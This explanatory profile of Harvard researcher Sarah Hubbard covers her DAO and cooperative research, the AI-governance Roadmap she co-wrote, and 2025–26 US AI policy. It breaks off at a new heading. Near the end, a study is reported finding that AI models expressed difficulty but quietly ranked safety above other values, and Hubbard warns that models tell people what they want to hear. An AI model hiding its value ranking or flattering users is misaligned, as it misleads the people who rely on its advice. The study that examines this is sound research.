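# Sarah Hubbard on democratic AI governance and state AI policy

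## Who is Sarah Hubbard, and what did she learn from studying Web3?

Sarah Hubbard is a technologist and policy researcher at Harvard University, where she is Associate Director for Technology and Democracy at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. She works on who owns digital technology, who sets its rules, and how ordinary people could have more of a say in both. She first studied organisations that run on blockchains, then turned to artificial intelligence and co-wrote a roadmap for governing it. The roadmap builds on power-sharing liberalism, a theory that holds people's right to take part in government to be as important as their right to be left alone.

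Before moving into research, Hubbard led teams at Apple and Microsoft that built products around AI, machine learning and intelligent devices. She has also worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and done research with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab. The Belfer Center, a Harvard institute for science and international affairs, introduced her as one of its 2021–22 Technology and Public Purpose fellows. Former defence secretary Ash Carter founded the fellowship programme to steer new technology toward the public good. She was still a fellow in July 2023, and most of her writing on Web3 dates from the fellowship.

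### The Allen Lab and GETTING-Plurality

The political philosopher Danielle Allen directs the Allen Lab, part of Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* gives two premises for the lab's work. The first is that policymakers should judge every policy partly by its effect on democracy, rather than treat democracy as a separate field. The second is that institutions and civic life decline together, because people withdraw from a government that ignores them, and the government then has even less reason to listen.

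Hubbard's part of the lab develops technology policy, looks for ways governments can use new tools, and trains people who can handle both the ethics and the engineering. Its work centres on GETTING-Plurality, a research network of philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists. The name is short for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance", which covers both governing technology and using technology to govern. "Plurality" refers to the idea that human intelligence takes many forms, so a society does better by combining different people's knowledge than by looking for one best mind. Plural technology is designed with this idea in mind, to help diverse groups cooperate and govern themselves.

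Allen led the network from its launch. The Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page for technology and democracy lists Hubbard among the leadership, with Allen and the political scientist Allison Stanger, who was co-director from February 2024 to January 2026. Hubbard and Stanger are the network's two representatives in *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan*, its reply to a federal request for ideas. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality* lists partners, including Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project, but no funders. The Ash Center's descriptions of the lab don't name any funders either.

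The launch announcement also listed "digitally-empowered equitable ownership and governance" among the network's subjects. Hubbard had been studying a live experiment in exactly that.

### Blockchains, Web3 and DAOs

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and no single person or company controls it. Web3 is a loose name for internet services that run on blockchains. The number comes from a simplified history of the internet, in which the first web consisted of static pages, the second concentrated power in a few large companies funded by advertising, and the third is a movement to return some of that power to users.

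The Web3 invention that interested Hubbard most was the DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization. Its members pool money and decide together how to spend it, and software does some of the work that a treasurer or a lawyer would otherwise do. Hubbard (2023), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Policy Considerations in the United States*, explained the parts for policymakers:

- A *token* is a digital asset that can carry a vote, a share of the treasury, or simply admission to a private chat room.
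- A *smart contract* is a program on the blockchain that holds the organisation's rules and carries them out. If members agree to a payment, the program releases the money as soon as the proposal has enough votes.
- A *multi-signature wallet* is a shared account that opens only when several keyholders approve, typically three out of five.

Hubbard found that many DAOs were much less automatic than the name suggests. Members argue on forums and in chat groups, and the formal vote is sometimes only a signal that someone still has to act on.

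Hubbard argued for taking Web3 seriously in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2022. She called Web3 the next catalyst for human coordination, after earlier ones such as democracy and PowerPoint, and traced its appeal to three social trends. People were tired of giving up their data in exchange for online services while a few companies grew powerful as middlemen. Trust in government had fallen, and in the United States it had stayed low for nearly two decades. And 71 percent of the world's population lived in countries where income inequality had grown. She argued that users now wanted a share of the wealth that platforms made from them.

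These trends explain why people would want an alternative, but they don't show that a blockchain provides one. Inequality is an obvious problem, since most tokens are for sale and wealthier people can buy more of them.

Hubbard's answer at that stage relied on comparing DAOs with cooperatives, which are businesses owned and run by their members. She thought cooperatives were closest to DAOs in their ideals, and pointed out that they employ about a tenth of the world's workers. DAOs added software that lets strangers on different continents make and carry out decisions without having to trust one another. But she also mentioned that DAO members could buy their voting tokens and cash them out at any time. That makes them rather like shareholders, so DAOs resemble cooperatives less in their voting than in their ideals.

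Her examples showed how quickly such groups could raise money. UkraineDAO gave more than $7 million to Ukrainian organisations after the Russian invasion. ConstitutionDAO raised $47 million to bid for an original copy of the US Constitution. Several DAOs held over $1 billion each. The largest sum in the essay, though, was the $7.6 billion that one venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, was putting into Web3, which fits poorly with the movement's opposition to concentrated power.

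Hubbard acknowledged the scams and get-rich-quick schemes in Web3. She compared the field to the early internet, which had plenty of both, and concluded that dismissing all of it would be a mistake. She wrote that she was sceptical of the hype and hopeful about the movement behind it. For her fellowship, she set out to study where DAOs work better than other organisations, what DAOs and cooperatives could learn from each other, and which voting rules are fairest.

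### What the case profiles found

*Case Profiles of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Hubbard, Trivedi and Sharma, 2023) gives the fullest answer to the first of these questions. Between September 2022 and May 2023, the three researchers interviewed 22 contributors to 13 DAOs and read forums, group chats, voting records and transactions. They chose DAOs for their influence, maturity, team size and treasury size. The sample therefore leans toward groups that had already had some success, and we can't use it to judge how common any problem is among the thousands of others.

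The most general finding was a tension between participation and getting things done. When DAOs put too many decisions to their members, members grew tired and stopped caring, so many groups let them hand their votes to delegates. PleasrDAO and MakerDAO had both begun to develop something like a parliament or a board. PleasrDAO, which buys art of cultural importance to the internet, once voted on everything down to employees' salaries. It later gave some of those decisions to an advisory council and kept the vote for matters such as large purchases. MakerDAO, which manages a digital currency pegged to the dollar, paid its recognised delegates up to $10,000 a month, in proportion to the votes they carried.

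Some people also had power that the rules did not mention. Hubbard and colleagues called this pattern "shadow hierarchies". Founders, early team members and big personalities could have as much influence as a company's managers, but no organisation chart showed it. At KlimaDAO, which trades in carbon credits, token holders voted on decisions, while members of the core team held the keys to the wallets used to carry them out. Venture capital firms sometimes owned enough of a DAO's tokens to have outsized influence on a vote, which caused friction in many projects.

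ConstitutionDAO looks much less impressive in the profiles than it did in the 2022 essay. More than 17,000 people gave money within seven days, and about a third of them had set up a crypto wallet for the first time. Then the group lost the auction, and nobody had decided beforehand how votes would work. The administrators announced a new token for future projects and then dropped the idea, both without asking anyone. Refunds went through a congested blockchain with high transaction fees, so giving money and getting it back cost a donor between $120 and $180, or 60 to 90 percent of the median gift of about $200.

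Some of the numbers in this work call for caution. Hubbard's May 2023 policy brief reported that CityDAO, a project to own land collectively, had over 5,000 token holders in more than 500 cities. Two months later, the profiles reported over 10,000 token holders in more than 100 cities. Both cite CityDAO's own website.

### One token, one vote

Many of the 13 DAOs were moving away from the rule that each token carries one vote. An invented example shows why.

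Suppose ten people own a photo-sharing site through 100 tokens. One, an investor, holds 55, and the other nine hold 5 each. The investor proposes to fill the site with advertising and pay out the income per token, which would give the investor 55 cents of every dollar. The other nine use the site every day and vote against the proposal.

| Voting rule | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 55 | 45 | Passes |
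| One vote per member | 1 | 9 | Fails |
| Quadratic voting, with tokens as credits | 7.4 | 20.1 | Fails |

Under the first rule, the site works like an ordinary company with a majority shareholder. Anyone rich enough to buy enough tokens can control its decisions, including those that would make them richer. For Hubbard this is a serious objection, because distrust of concentrated wealth was one of the reasons she cared about Web3.

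One argument for token voting is that the people with the most money in a project lose the most if it fails. Another is that it works without anyone knowing who the voters are, since 55 tokens carry 55 votes whether they are in one wallet or fifty.

Hubbard never settled on a single replacement, but the one that recurs in her work is quadratic voting, in which a voter who uses *k* credits on a question gets √*k* votes. In the textbook version, everyone receives the same number of credits, and votes reflect how strongly people feel. If tokens serve as the credits, wealthier members still get more votes, but their advantage is smaller. The investor in the example has eleven times as many tokens as any other member but only about 3.3 times as many votes.

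The investor can undo this by opening eleven wallets, putting 5 tokens in each, and casting 24.6 votes against the others' 20.1. (One vote per member has the same weakness if the software counts wallets, since the investor then wins eleven to nine.) Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The defence is to prove that every voter is a separate person, which is hard in a system built around anonymity. Low turnout can also let the investor win. If only three of the nine others vote, their 6.7 quadratic votes lose to the investor's 7.4, though they would still win three to one under one vote per member.

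Because people could buy its voting tokens, CityDAO feared that a few buyers would control its decisions. It switched to quadratic voting with a minimum turnout and looked into ways to verify that each voter was a distinct person. Hubbard and colleagues called the switch successful but gave no vote counts from before and after it. They also reported a plan for CityDAO's next land project to sell expensive tokens to 20 or 30 other DAOs instead of cheap ones to thousands of individuals.

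The profiles contain no turnout rates for the 13 organisations and no comparable figures for how many votes the largest holders controlled. Their evidence also stops in May 2023, when several of the changes were new. Hubbard's Web3 studies are too old to show whether quadratic voting has spread power in DAOs, which would require vote counts from 2025 and 2026.

### What cooperatives and DAOs could borrow from each other

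Cooperatives have long given each member one vote, whatever their stake. *Toward Equitable Ownership and Governance in the Digital Public Sphere* (Spelliscy, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) proposed combining that tradition with the DAOs' software to compete with the big technology companies. Hubbard wrote it with Connor Spelliscy and Samuel Vance-Law of the DAO Research Collective, and Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who studies cooperatives. They argued that users needed alternatives because companies that profit from data have little reason to reform themselves, and American courts and regulators had failed to make them. They expected AI to make matters worse, since it needs so much data and computing power that it favours firms that are already large.

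Cooperatives hadn't provided it, and the four authors acknowledged several reasons. Member control slows decisions. Lenders usually want a personal guarantee, which is hard to get from a cooperative with thousands of owners. Many cooperatives tell their members little about the treasury or managers' pay. Turnout can be very low. At nearly two-thirds of America's electric cooperatives, fewer than 10 percent of members vote in board elections.

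Spelliscy and colleagues found a DAO tool for each of these. Votes and payments on a public blockchain would let every member inspect the accounts. Coordinape, a program that lets colleagues award each other tokens for useful work, could help divide earnings fairly. A reputation score that nobody can sell could identify members who break the rules. They imagined using these tools on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independent servers. Mastodon grew from 300,000 to 2.5 million users in autumn 2022 amid turmoil at Twitter. A few of its servers are already cooperatives, including one that Schneider co-founded.

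The tools would probably improve transparency, since a public ledger shows what a quarterly letter to members can hide. The case that they would raise turnout is weak. Spelliscy and colleagues described software that turns members' tasks into a game, but offered no evidence that it raises participation, and a month later the case profiles reported voter fatigue in the organisations that had built such tools. A permanent public record of each member's conduct is also hard to reconcile with anonymity, which the DAO contributors in Hubbard's policy research valued because it let them speak freely.

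Raising money is the hardest case. DAOs do it by selling tokens, but a cooperative that sold voting tokens would let in investors like the one in the example above. Some DAOs separate the tokens that earn income from those that carry votes, which would help, although American securities law left it unclear whether such sales were legal.

The authors wrote far less about what DAOs could learn from cooperatives. They urged DAOs to learn from a century and a half of cooperative practice but gave little detail. The most useful lessons are probably in their description of how cooperatives run. Each member has one vote, and earnings are shared according to how much each member uses or contributes to the business, regardless of initial investment.

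### What the authors asked of government

Spelliscy and colleagues wanted three policy changes, starting with easier access to capital. They backed the Capital for Cooperatives Act, a bill to let cooperatives take federally supported small-business loans without the usual personal guarantee. They cited rural electrification as a precedent. In the mid-1930s only a tenth of rural Americans had electricity, and private utilities turned down federal loans to serve the rest because the profits looked too small. Farmers' cooperatives took the loans and built the lines. This is a strong argument for public credit, but it is unrelated to blockchains.

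They also wanted antitrust law to account for more than prices, which are a poor measure of the harm a free service does, and to stop treating alliances of small producers as cartels.

The remaining request was legal clarity for DAOs. A DAO without a legal form may count as a general partnership, which can leave each member liable for all its debts. In a case against Ooki DAO, federal regulators argued that the members who voted were personally responsible for its actions. Wyoming, Tennessee and Vermont had created special company forms that limit liability, but Hubbard compared the options and showed that these forms require members to disclose their identities and the organisation to keep an agent in the state. Many DAOs preferred to register abroad or not at all. She considered the state laws a positive first step, but the joint report the following month called most of them ineffective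 so far.

Lawyers and scholars had argued over the same problem in April 2023 at DAO Harvard, a three-day conference on research, law and policy. The Belfer Center's *DAO Harvard* programme listed Hubbard as the contact, and she later co-wrote the Center's *DAO Harvard Conference Recap*. One working group doubted that incorporation would solve the problem, because it conflicted with the nature of a DAO and did not reliably protect its members. The legal scholar Primavera De Filippi warned that decentralised technology is not the same as decentralised power, and Allen said venture capital was one way power could become concentrated again. The research day coincided with the release of *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2023), a survey of unanswered questions that Hubbard co-wrote with many others.

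Hubbard acknowledges in her policy brief that some of the projects her team studied did not need to be DAOs and could have worked within existing technology and law. People had chosen the form partly because nothing else made it easy for members in many countries to own something together. She therefore asked lawmakers to make ordinary organisations easier to form and run online, in addition to writing statutes for DAOs.

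## How does the roadmap she co-wrote propose to govern AI?

In her research on Web3, Hubbard studied groups that people choose to join. AI also affects people who never chose it, for example through an employer or a court, so much of the work of setting rules falls to governments. In January 2024, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues released a preprint, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (the Roadmap), that proposed how governments should do it.

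Hubbard wrote this first version with Danielle Allen, Woojin Lim, Allison Stanger, Shlomit Wagman and Kinney Zalesne. Lim was a Harvard undergraduate, Wagman was a research fellow at the Kennedy School, and Zalesne had helped run corporate strategy at Microsoft. All six declared that they had contributed equally, so readers can't credit any single proposal to Hubbard. *A roadmap for governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) is a revised version published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, with Omoaholo Omoakhalen, founder of Remake Africa, as a seventh author. Its abstract gives the number of recommendations as 17, one more than the preprint lists.

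The preprint also lists funders of the research network behind it: the Omidyar Network Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY, Microsoft and the Ash Center. Microsoft has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Some of the proposals, such as tougher antitrust enforcement, would be unwelcome to a company of its size, but licences for AI labs could hurt or help it, since they burden large firms and can also keep out new ones.

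Allen presented the paper at a network workshop, where the Stanford philosopher Rob Reich commented on it. The Ash Center's recording, *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, comes without a transcript or written summary of Reich's comments or Allen's reply.

### Power-sharing liberalism

The Roadmap is based on a theory from Allen's 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*. Liberalism, in the philosophical sense, is the tradition that puts individual freedom first, and Allen divides that freedom into negative and positive liberties. Negative liberties are freedoms from interference, such as privacy and freedom of conscience. Positive liberties are freedoms to take part in governing, such as voting and running for office.

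On Harvard Kennedy School's PolicyCast, Allen traced the distinction to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. She thinks people need both kinds of liberty, and that most AI safety work has dealt only with the negative kind. For instance, a company can check its hiring software for bias and guard applicants' data without giving anyone a say in whether employers should use such software. Power-sharing liberalism is meant to give positive liberties the same protection as negative ones.

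Allen and colleagues turn the theory into four propositions.

**Technology ought to advance human flourishing.** The roadmap treats this as a test that profit alone doesn't meet. Chemical companies polluted water until regulators made them bear the cost, and algorithms built to hold people's attention have made money while harming young people's mental health. The roadmap argues that consumer demand may justify releasing a product with minimal risks, but not a dangerous one.

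**Flourishing requires autonomy.** The authors believe people do well only when they can direct their own lives. They reject the bargain in which a government or company keeps people comfortable but makes their choices for them. They see it both in autocracies that offer prosperity in place of freedom and in products that offer convenience in place of understanding what is going on.

**Autonomy requires democratic governance.** Everyone lives under rules and customs that other people help to make. If you have no part in shaping them, you don't fully direct your own life, however well they protect your privacy.

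**Autonomy requires a material basis.** This proposition builds on the second rather than the third. People need a secure living to act freely. The authors also want people to take part in producing wealth, because they think work brings influence as well as income. They therefore favour AI that makes workers more capable over AI that replaces them. They want workers to share power with the owners of capital, but they don't want the state to take over markets.

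A critic is most likely to object to the third proposition. Allen and colleagues define autonomy to include a share in governing public life, so the need for democracy nearly follows from the definition. Someone who thinks autonomy means running your own life without interference could accept the first two propositions and still prefer strong privacy laws to wider participation. Allen and colleagues answer that shared rules constrain private life too. People therefore need good rules, but it is less clear that they need to help write them, especially when each person has one vote among millions.

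A more practical argument is that rulers who don't have to face voters also tend to stop protecting privacy and free speech. I find that easier to defend, but it makes voting valuable mainly as a safeguard, whereas Allen and colleagues hold that positive liberties matter as much as negative ones.

Governments had already started from other values. Allen and colleagues describe China's rules as built on socialist values, while Japan's stress human dignity and social benefit. Britain relied on existing law and regulators. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring by governments, and sets legal requirements for others, such as software that ranks job applicants. In the United States, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 (the preprint's main text misdates it to 10 October). The order combined safety and civil rights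 with the older American priorities of national security and economic competition. Allen and colleagues thought it neglected risks to democratic stability.

### Two kinds of risk

Some American courts use software to help decide who gets bail. If developers train it on records that reflect racial bias, its recommendations will reinforce that bias. Allen and colleagues call this a capabilities risk, because it comes from what the system itself does.

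If judges increasingly defer to the software instead of using their own judgement, the public may lose confidence in the courts, and the courts may become weaker as institutions. This is an interaction risk, which arises when an AI system's abilities interact with other social or biological systems. It would remain even if engineers removed all bias from the software, and better software might make it worse, since judges would have more reason to defer.

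The two risks therefore need different remedies. An audit can find bias in the software, but only rules for judges can settle how much they may delegate to it. Allen and colleagues want regulators to ask specialists in each field whether to restrict the technology or change something in the setting where it is used. The risks overlap somewhat, since biased software harms nobody until a court uses it, but separating them helps regulators notice harms that testing the software alone would miss.

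### The six tasks

**Mitigating harm** would fall mostly to existing agencies, which already enforce laws on discrimination, consumer protection, labour and health. Each would need an office with technical and ethical expertise, and a new AI regulatory body would coordinate them. The roadmap proposes starting from the EU's risk levels but also covering harms from making AI, including its energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. It also proposes that agencies consider damage to whole systems, such as public trust or the labour market, as well as to individuals.

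For low-risk products, the roadmap suggests an industry-funded certification board, which NIST, the federal standards agency, might help set up. Developers would declare their own products low-risk, and the regulator would routinely audit the board's catalogue. The scheme would save public money, but it depends on those audits catching developers who understate how risky their products are.

**Seeing and mastering emergent capabilities** means finding out what new models can do before they cause damage. The regulator would license labs whose research it expected to produce new capabilities. To keep a licence, a lab would have to evaluate its models throughout training and after release, and meet security standards. The regulator would also set conditions that a model with new capabilities must meet before release.

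This licensing proposal went well beyond Biden's order, which required companies with enough computing power to register with the Commerce Department but gave the department no licensing power. On PolicyCast, Allen later compared the idea to the way the government licenses its national laboratories. Licensing appears in the preprint's discussion of this task but not in its numbered recommendations, which mention oversight more generally.

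Under the roadmap, the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests so that the government didn't have to rely on companies' claims about what their models could do. These tests require a lot of computing power, so the roadmap calls for the Department of Energy to invest in machines independent of the private sector. Renting computers from the companies being tested would create a conflict of interest.

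The roadmap is less clear about who the regulator would be. In one place it calls for a free-standing body, and in another it gives the American role to the Commerce Department. An independent agency would probably be better protected from a president's changing priorities, but Congress would have to create it. The roadmap also sets no threshold for which labs need a licence. Labs can't always predict what a model will be able to do, so a rule based on expected capabilities would be hard to apply without a substitute measure, such as the computing power used in training.

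**Blocking bad actors** covers fraud, deepfakes, cyberattacks and money laundering. The authors recommend making AI systems easier to audit, sharing information about security incidents across borders, and building tools that identify synthetic content. They also want more red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They do not assign this work to a particular agency, and they admit that developers' safeguards have not completely worked. Open-source models are even harder to safeguard because anyone can modify them outside the developer's control.

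**Steering toward public goods** means paying for useful things that companies have little reason to build. Allen and colleagues suggest spending public research money on personalised education, drug development and ways for citizens to take part in politics. Legislators could also offer tax credits or research funds to companies that let the public help design their products.

**Building human capital** is mainly a job for universities and government employers. Universities with many technical graduates would encourage an expectation that they spend part of their careers in national service. Agencies would include people trained in ethics on their AI teams. The authors say Biden's order mentioned this in its principles but left it out of its hiring plans.

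**Strengthening democratic steering capacity** addresses a problem that the other tasks create. They move power from technology executives to federal agencies, which helps the public only if the public can control the agencies. The authors recommend ranked-choice or approval voting and non-partisan primaries, which states and local governments could introduce. In ranked-choice voting, people list candidates in order of preference, so a candidate who attacks a rival risks losing second-choice votes from the rival's supporters. The authors hope this would reduce demand for toxic campaign material, which AI makes cheap to produce.

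Hubbard and her co-authors simply recommend adopting these reforms, but in their discussion they are more cautious and ask political scientists to keep studying them. They also want Congress to fund civic education, and governments and philanthropists to pay for digital tools that improve representation. One of their examples is Polis, software used in Taiwan to find points of agreement among people who disagree.

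### Companies and other countries

Domestically, Hubbard and her co-authors expect existing agencies and coordinating councils to do most of the governing, with help from antitrust law. They are less sure how to govern the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's troubles with its nonprofit board showed how hard it is to serve a public mission and private investors at once. They suggest limits on investment, conditions on tax-exempt status, and experiments such as putting members of the public on boards or consulting citizens' assemblies.

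They also propose an international accord in which countries would promise not to be the first to use generative AI against civilians or digital infrastructure, and not to allow unregulated open-source releases. As models for a body to oversee such rules, they mention the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global policy on money laundering.

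The second model looks more practical for AI because it already works through national governments and private companies. A promise about cyberattacks would also be hard to verify. Unlike centrifuges, which inspectors can count, hostile programs are easy to copy and hide, and investigators often struggle to prove who used them.

### Present harms and existential risk

Allen and colleagues say that existing agencies can deal with AI's present harms, such as biased policing software and violations of privacy, while a new body watches for dangerous capabilities. People who work on AI governance often disagree about whether to focus on present harms or on the risk that future systems will cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. Allen and colleagues call this a false choice and see the problem as organisational rather than philosophical.

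They are right about much of the daily work. A civil rights office that audits bail software doesn't get in the way of a laboratory testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Both would benefit from better technical staff and public computing power.

But the two offices would still compete for money. Imagine a government that can afford one more team of engineers. The team could audit bail software and prevent 1,000 wrongful detentions a year. Or it could test frontier models and cut the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Testing the models would save an average of 5,000 lives a year, or 50 if the true reduction in risk were a hundred times smaller.

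Nobody can measure such a small probability with much confidence, and people also disagree about how to weigh an injustice that is sure to happen against an unlikely disaster. Each office can have its own staff, but whoever divides the budget still needs a view on both questions.

Some decisions also affect both kinds of danger. Open-source models let outside researchers look for bias and small companies compete with large ones, but they also let criminals remove safeguards. Allen and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and cite a joint statement, released by Mozilla, whose signatories argued that openness improves safety. Two well-run agencies could give opposite advice on whether to allow a model's release.

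The authors also take a side in this debate. They write that people concerned with extreme risks have "taken cues from science fiction", and they describe the feared catastrophes as unlikely. Anyone who thinks the danger is greater will want the new body to get a larger share of the budget, so the authors' organisational proposal depends partly on a disputed judgement about risk.

### What happened to the plan

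The Roadmap relied on Biden's order for many of its practical details, including the Commerce Department's register and the Energy Department's testing tools. Loesel (2026) recounts in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that President Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The revocation ended the order's requirement that frontier labs share safety test results. The journal version of the Roadmap came out the same month.

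Hubbard's network then gave the new administration more modest advice. In a response that names Hubbard as a contributor, the GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) kept the proposals for public computing, national service and a global body like the Financial Action Task Force. It also asked the White House to preserve the US AI Safety Institute. But it left out licensing and asked the government only to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary". The change may have been tactical, since the administration had just dropped a requirement much weaker than licensing. Allen, speaking for herself on PolicyCast after Trump's return, still wanted the government to license frontier labs.

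Federal policy moved partway back toward the Roadmap in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, similar to the information sharing on security incidents that the Roadmap called for.

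Participation is officially voluntary. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements. Events that month cast doubt on how voluntary participation was. The administration temporarily forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Fable model over security fears. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-vetted organisations, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed to pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the progressive Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both described the result as a licensing system in practice.

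Trump's order most resembles the Roadmap in giving the government power to examine a model and delay its release. Allen and colleagues wanted the Commerce and Energy Departments to lead, but the order gives central roles to the National Security Agency and the Treasury (Austin and Barsky, 2026). The Roadmap also called for clear standards and for regulators who answer to the public. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, so voters cannot judge the rules or how officials apply them.

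## Who should decide what values AI systems follow?

Licences and audits can keep a dangerous model off the market, but a model that passes every safety test still has to answer moral questions. If someone asks a chatbot whether to report a friend's tax fraud, any firm advice will prioritise either honesty or loyalty. Hubbard has studied how models rank such values and argued that the public should have a say in the ranking.

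### How the researchers tested four models

In *Crocodile Tears* (2025), later published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu asked whether people can trust the moral judgement of AI models. David Kidd applies psychological methods to moral questions at Harvard, and Andrei Stupu wrote his doctoral thesis on what he calls ethical-moral intelligence. The three researchers were concerned that people already trust AI on moral questions. In earlier research by others, Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

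The three authors divide ethical-moral intelligence in AI into four dimensions:

- *Moral expertise* is knowledge of moral issues and the ability to argue credibly for a solution.
- *Moral sensitivity* is the ability to recognise a moral issue, even when the user hasn't asked about one.
- *Coherence* is consistency between stated beliefs and actual choices.
- *Transparency* is openness about the values and reasoning behind an answer.

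Stupu combined the views of experts to develop his original theory, which was about people. It included qualities such as kindness and forgiveness, which the authors dropped because AI models have no emotions. They designed their experiment to test only sensitivity, but they also draw conclusions about coherence and transparency.

They took the test from *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, by the Zurich psychologists Hanselmann and Tanner (2008). The paper is about "sacred" values, which people refuse to trade for money or convenience. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against higher production. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary values, such as salary and holidays, and a tragic trade-off is between two sacred ones.

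In April 2025, Hubbard and her co-authors gave these dilemmas to GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 15 times, each time in a new conversation, and every run included one dilemma of each kind.

One of the tragic dilemmas asks the model to act as a chief executive whose company has a factory in China. Critics have attacked the factory's working conditions, and management is considering safety improvements. The model rates its agreement with five statements that measure whether it treats safety as a sacred value. It is then told that the company's factories are discharging waste and pollutants, and it rates environmental protection in the same way. Management approves both projects, but the budget covers only one. The model marks its choice on a scale from 1 (clearly safety) to 7 (clearly the environment), then answers five questions about how difficult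 the decision was.

In the other tragic dilemma, a village must choose between flood defences and job training for unemployed young people. The table combines both versions and compares the models' difficulty ratings with those of the students in Hanselmann and Tanner's second experiment.

| | Taboo | Routine | Tragic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty for students (1–7) | 3.11 | 3.77 | 4.64 |
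| Average difficulty for AI models (1–7) | 2.30 | 4.93 | 4.69 |
| AI runs favouring option 1 | 60 | 26 | 52 |
| AI runs at the midpoint | 0 | 31 | 6 |
| AI runs favouring option 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Like the students, the models rated taboo trade-offs as the easiest. The students found tragic choices harder than routine ones, but the models rated the two about equally hard. GPT-4o was the most like the students, matching their order of difficulty in 13 of its 15 runs, while Claude matched it only once.

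The paper's title comes from the models' choices. In the tragic dilemmas, the models favoured option 1, which was factory safety or flood defences, in 87 percent of runs while rating the decision as difficult. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models shed crocodile tears, because they express concern for both values but nearly always put immediate physical safety above the environment, education and jobs, without telling the user about this ranking.

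### What the experiment can't show

The models' preferences were consistent but fairly mild. On the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, their choices in the tragic dilemmas averaged 2.65, compared with 1.48 in the taboo dilemmas. *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*, the Ash Center's press release about the study, overstates this result by calling the choices "sweeping" and "decisive". A model can lean slightly toward safety every time and still accurately describe the choice as hard.

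The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Hubbard and her co-authors say that people choose between tragic options more or less at random. Hanselmann and Tanner never analysed their participants' choices, but they published the averages. The average for the factory dilemma was 3.93, almost exactly neutral. An average can be neutral without anyone choosing at random, as it would be if half the students always favoured safety and the other half always favoured the environment. Running Claude 15 times is more like asking one person 15 times than like asking 15 people, so its consistency doesn't show that its expressions of difficulty are insincere.

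In their first experiment, the Zurich psychologists had students weigh factory safety against saving the jobs of a third of the workforce. The students averaged 2.79, so they leaned toward safety about as much as the models did.

The order of the options may explain some of the models' preference. Hanselmann and Tanner randomised the order in their second experiment, but Hubbard and her co-authors don't say whether they did. Their models also favoured option 1 over option 2 by 26 runs to 3 in the routine dilemma, although the students tended to prefer option 1 too.

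The working paper suggests that the models may not have recognised the tragic dilemmas as tragic. The ratings of how sacred each option was could help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them for those dilemmas.

The test also used a few fixed stories, as its authors acknowledge. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the context of moral dilemmas in *Between Rules and Reality*, and nearly all of the 22 language models they tested changed their judgements. A ranking from the factory story may therefore not hold when the details change.

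Kidd called all four models "now outdated" in the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), though he still thought they gave an illusion of moral intelligence. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5 and Fable, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6. Only a new test could show whether the newer models rank values the same way.

The best-supported finding is that four models from four companies leaned the same way. This matters even if the models were sincere. One adviser with a mild preference for safety has little influence on society, but a few chatbots with the same preference could influence millions of decisions. Their users couldn't easily notice the preference, since each sees only one answer.

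### What Hubbard thinks about moral advice from AI

In the Ash Center's *Q & A* about the paper, Hubbard says people shouldn't trust AI for moral advice "without exercising a lot of caution and discernment". She thinks people turn to it because it is always available and seems private and objective. But she says it mostly matches patterns in training material that often reflects Western, educated and affluent values. She also warns that models tend to give people the answers they want to hear.

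Hubbard thinks AI can have a role in moral questions, as long as it supports human judgement rather than replacing it. It could help people consider other perspectives, or ask them questions that make them reflect. She thinks a model should at least recognise moral questions on which it can't truly advise. If it does answer, it should explain its reasoning and how much weight it gives each value.

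The paper suggests that a simple fix might be to warn users about moral ambiguity and stop the model from recommending an action. That would work for the factory dilemma, but someone would have to decide which questions count as ambiguous. Some people consider abortion or eating meat a matter of conscience, while others think there is an obvious right answer. A company that told its model to stay neutral on these questions would be taking a position in that disagreement.

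Another proposal would replace single test scores with badges, each certifying that a model has a particular moral competence. A hospital, for example, could require certain badges before it used a model with patients. Buyers would learn more from badges than from one overall score, but whoever designed the badges would have to decide what moral competence is.

### Companies, experts or the public

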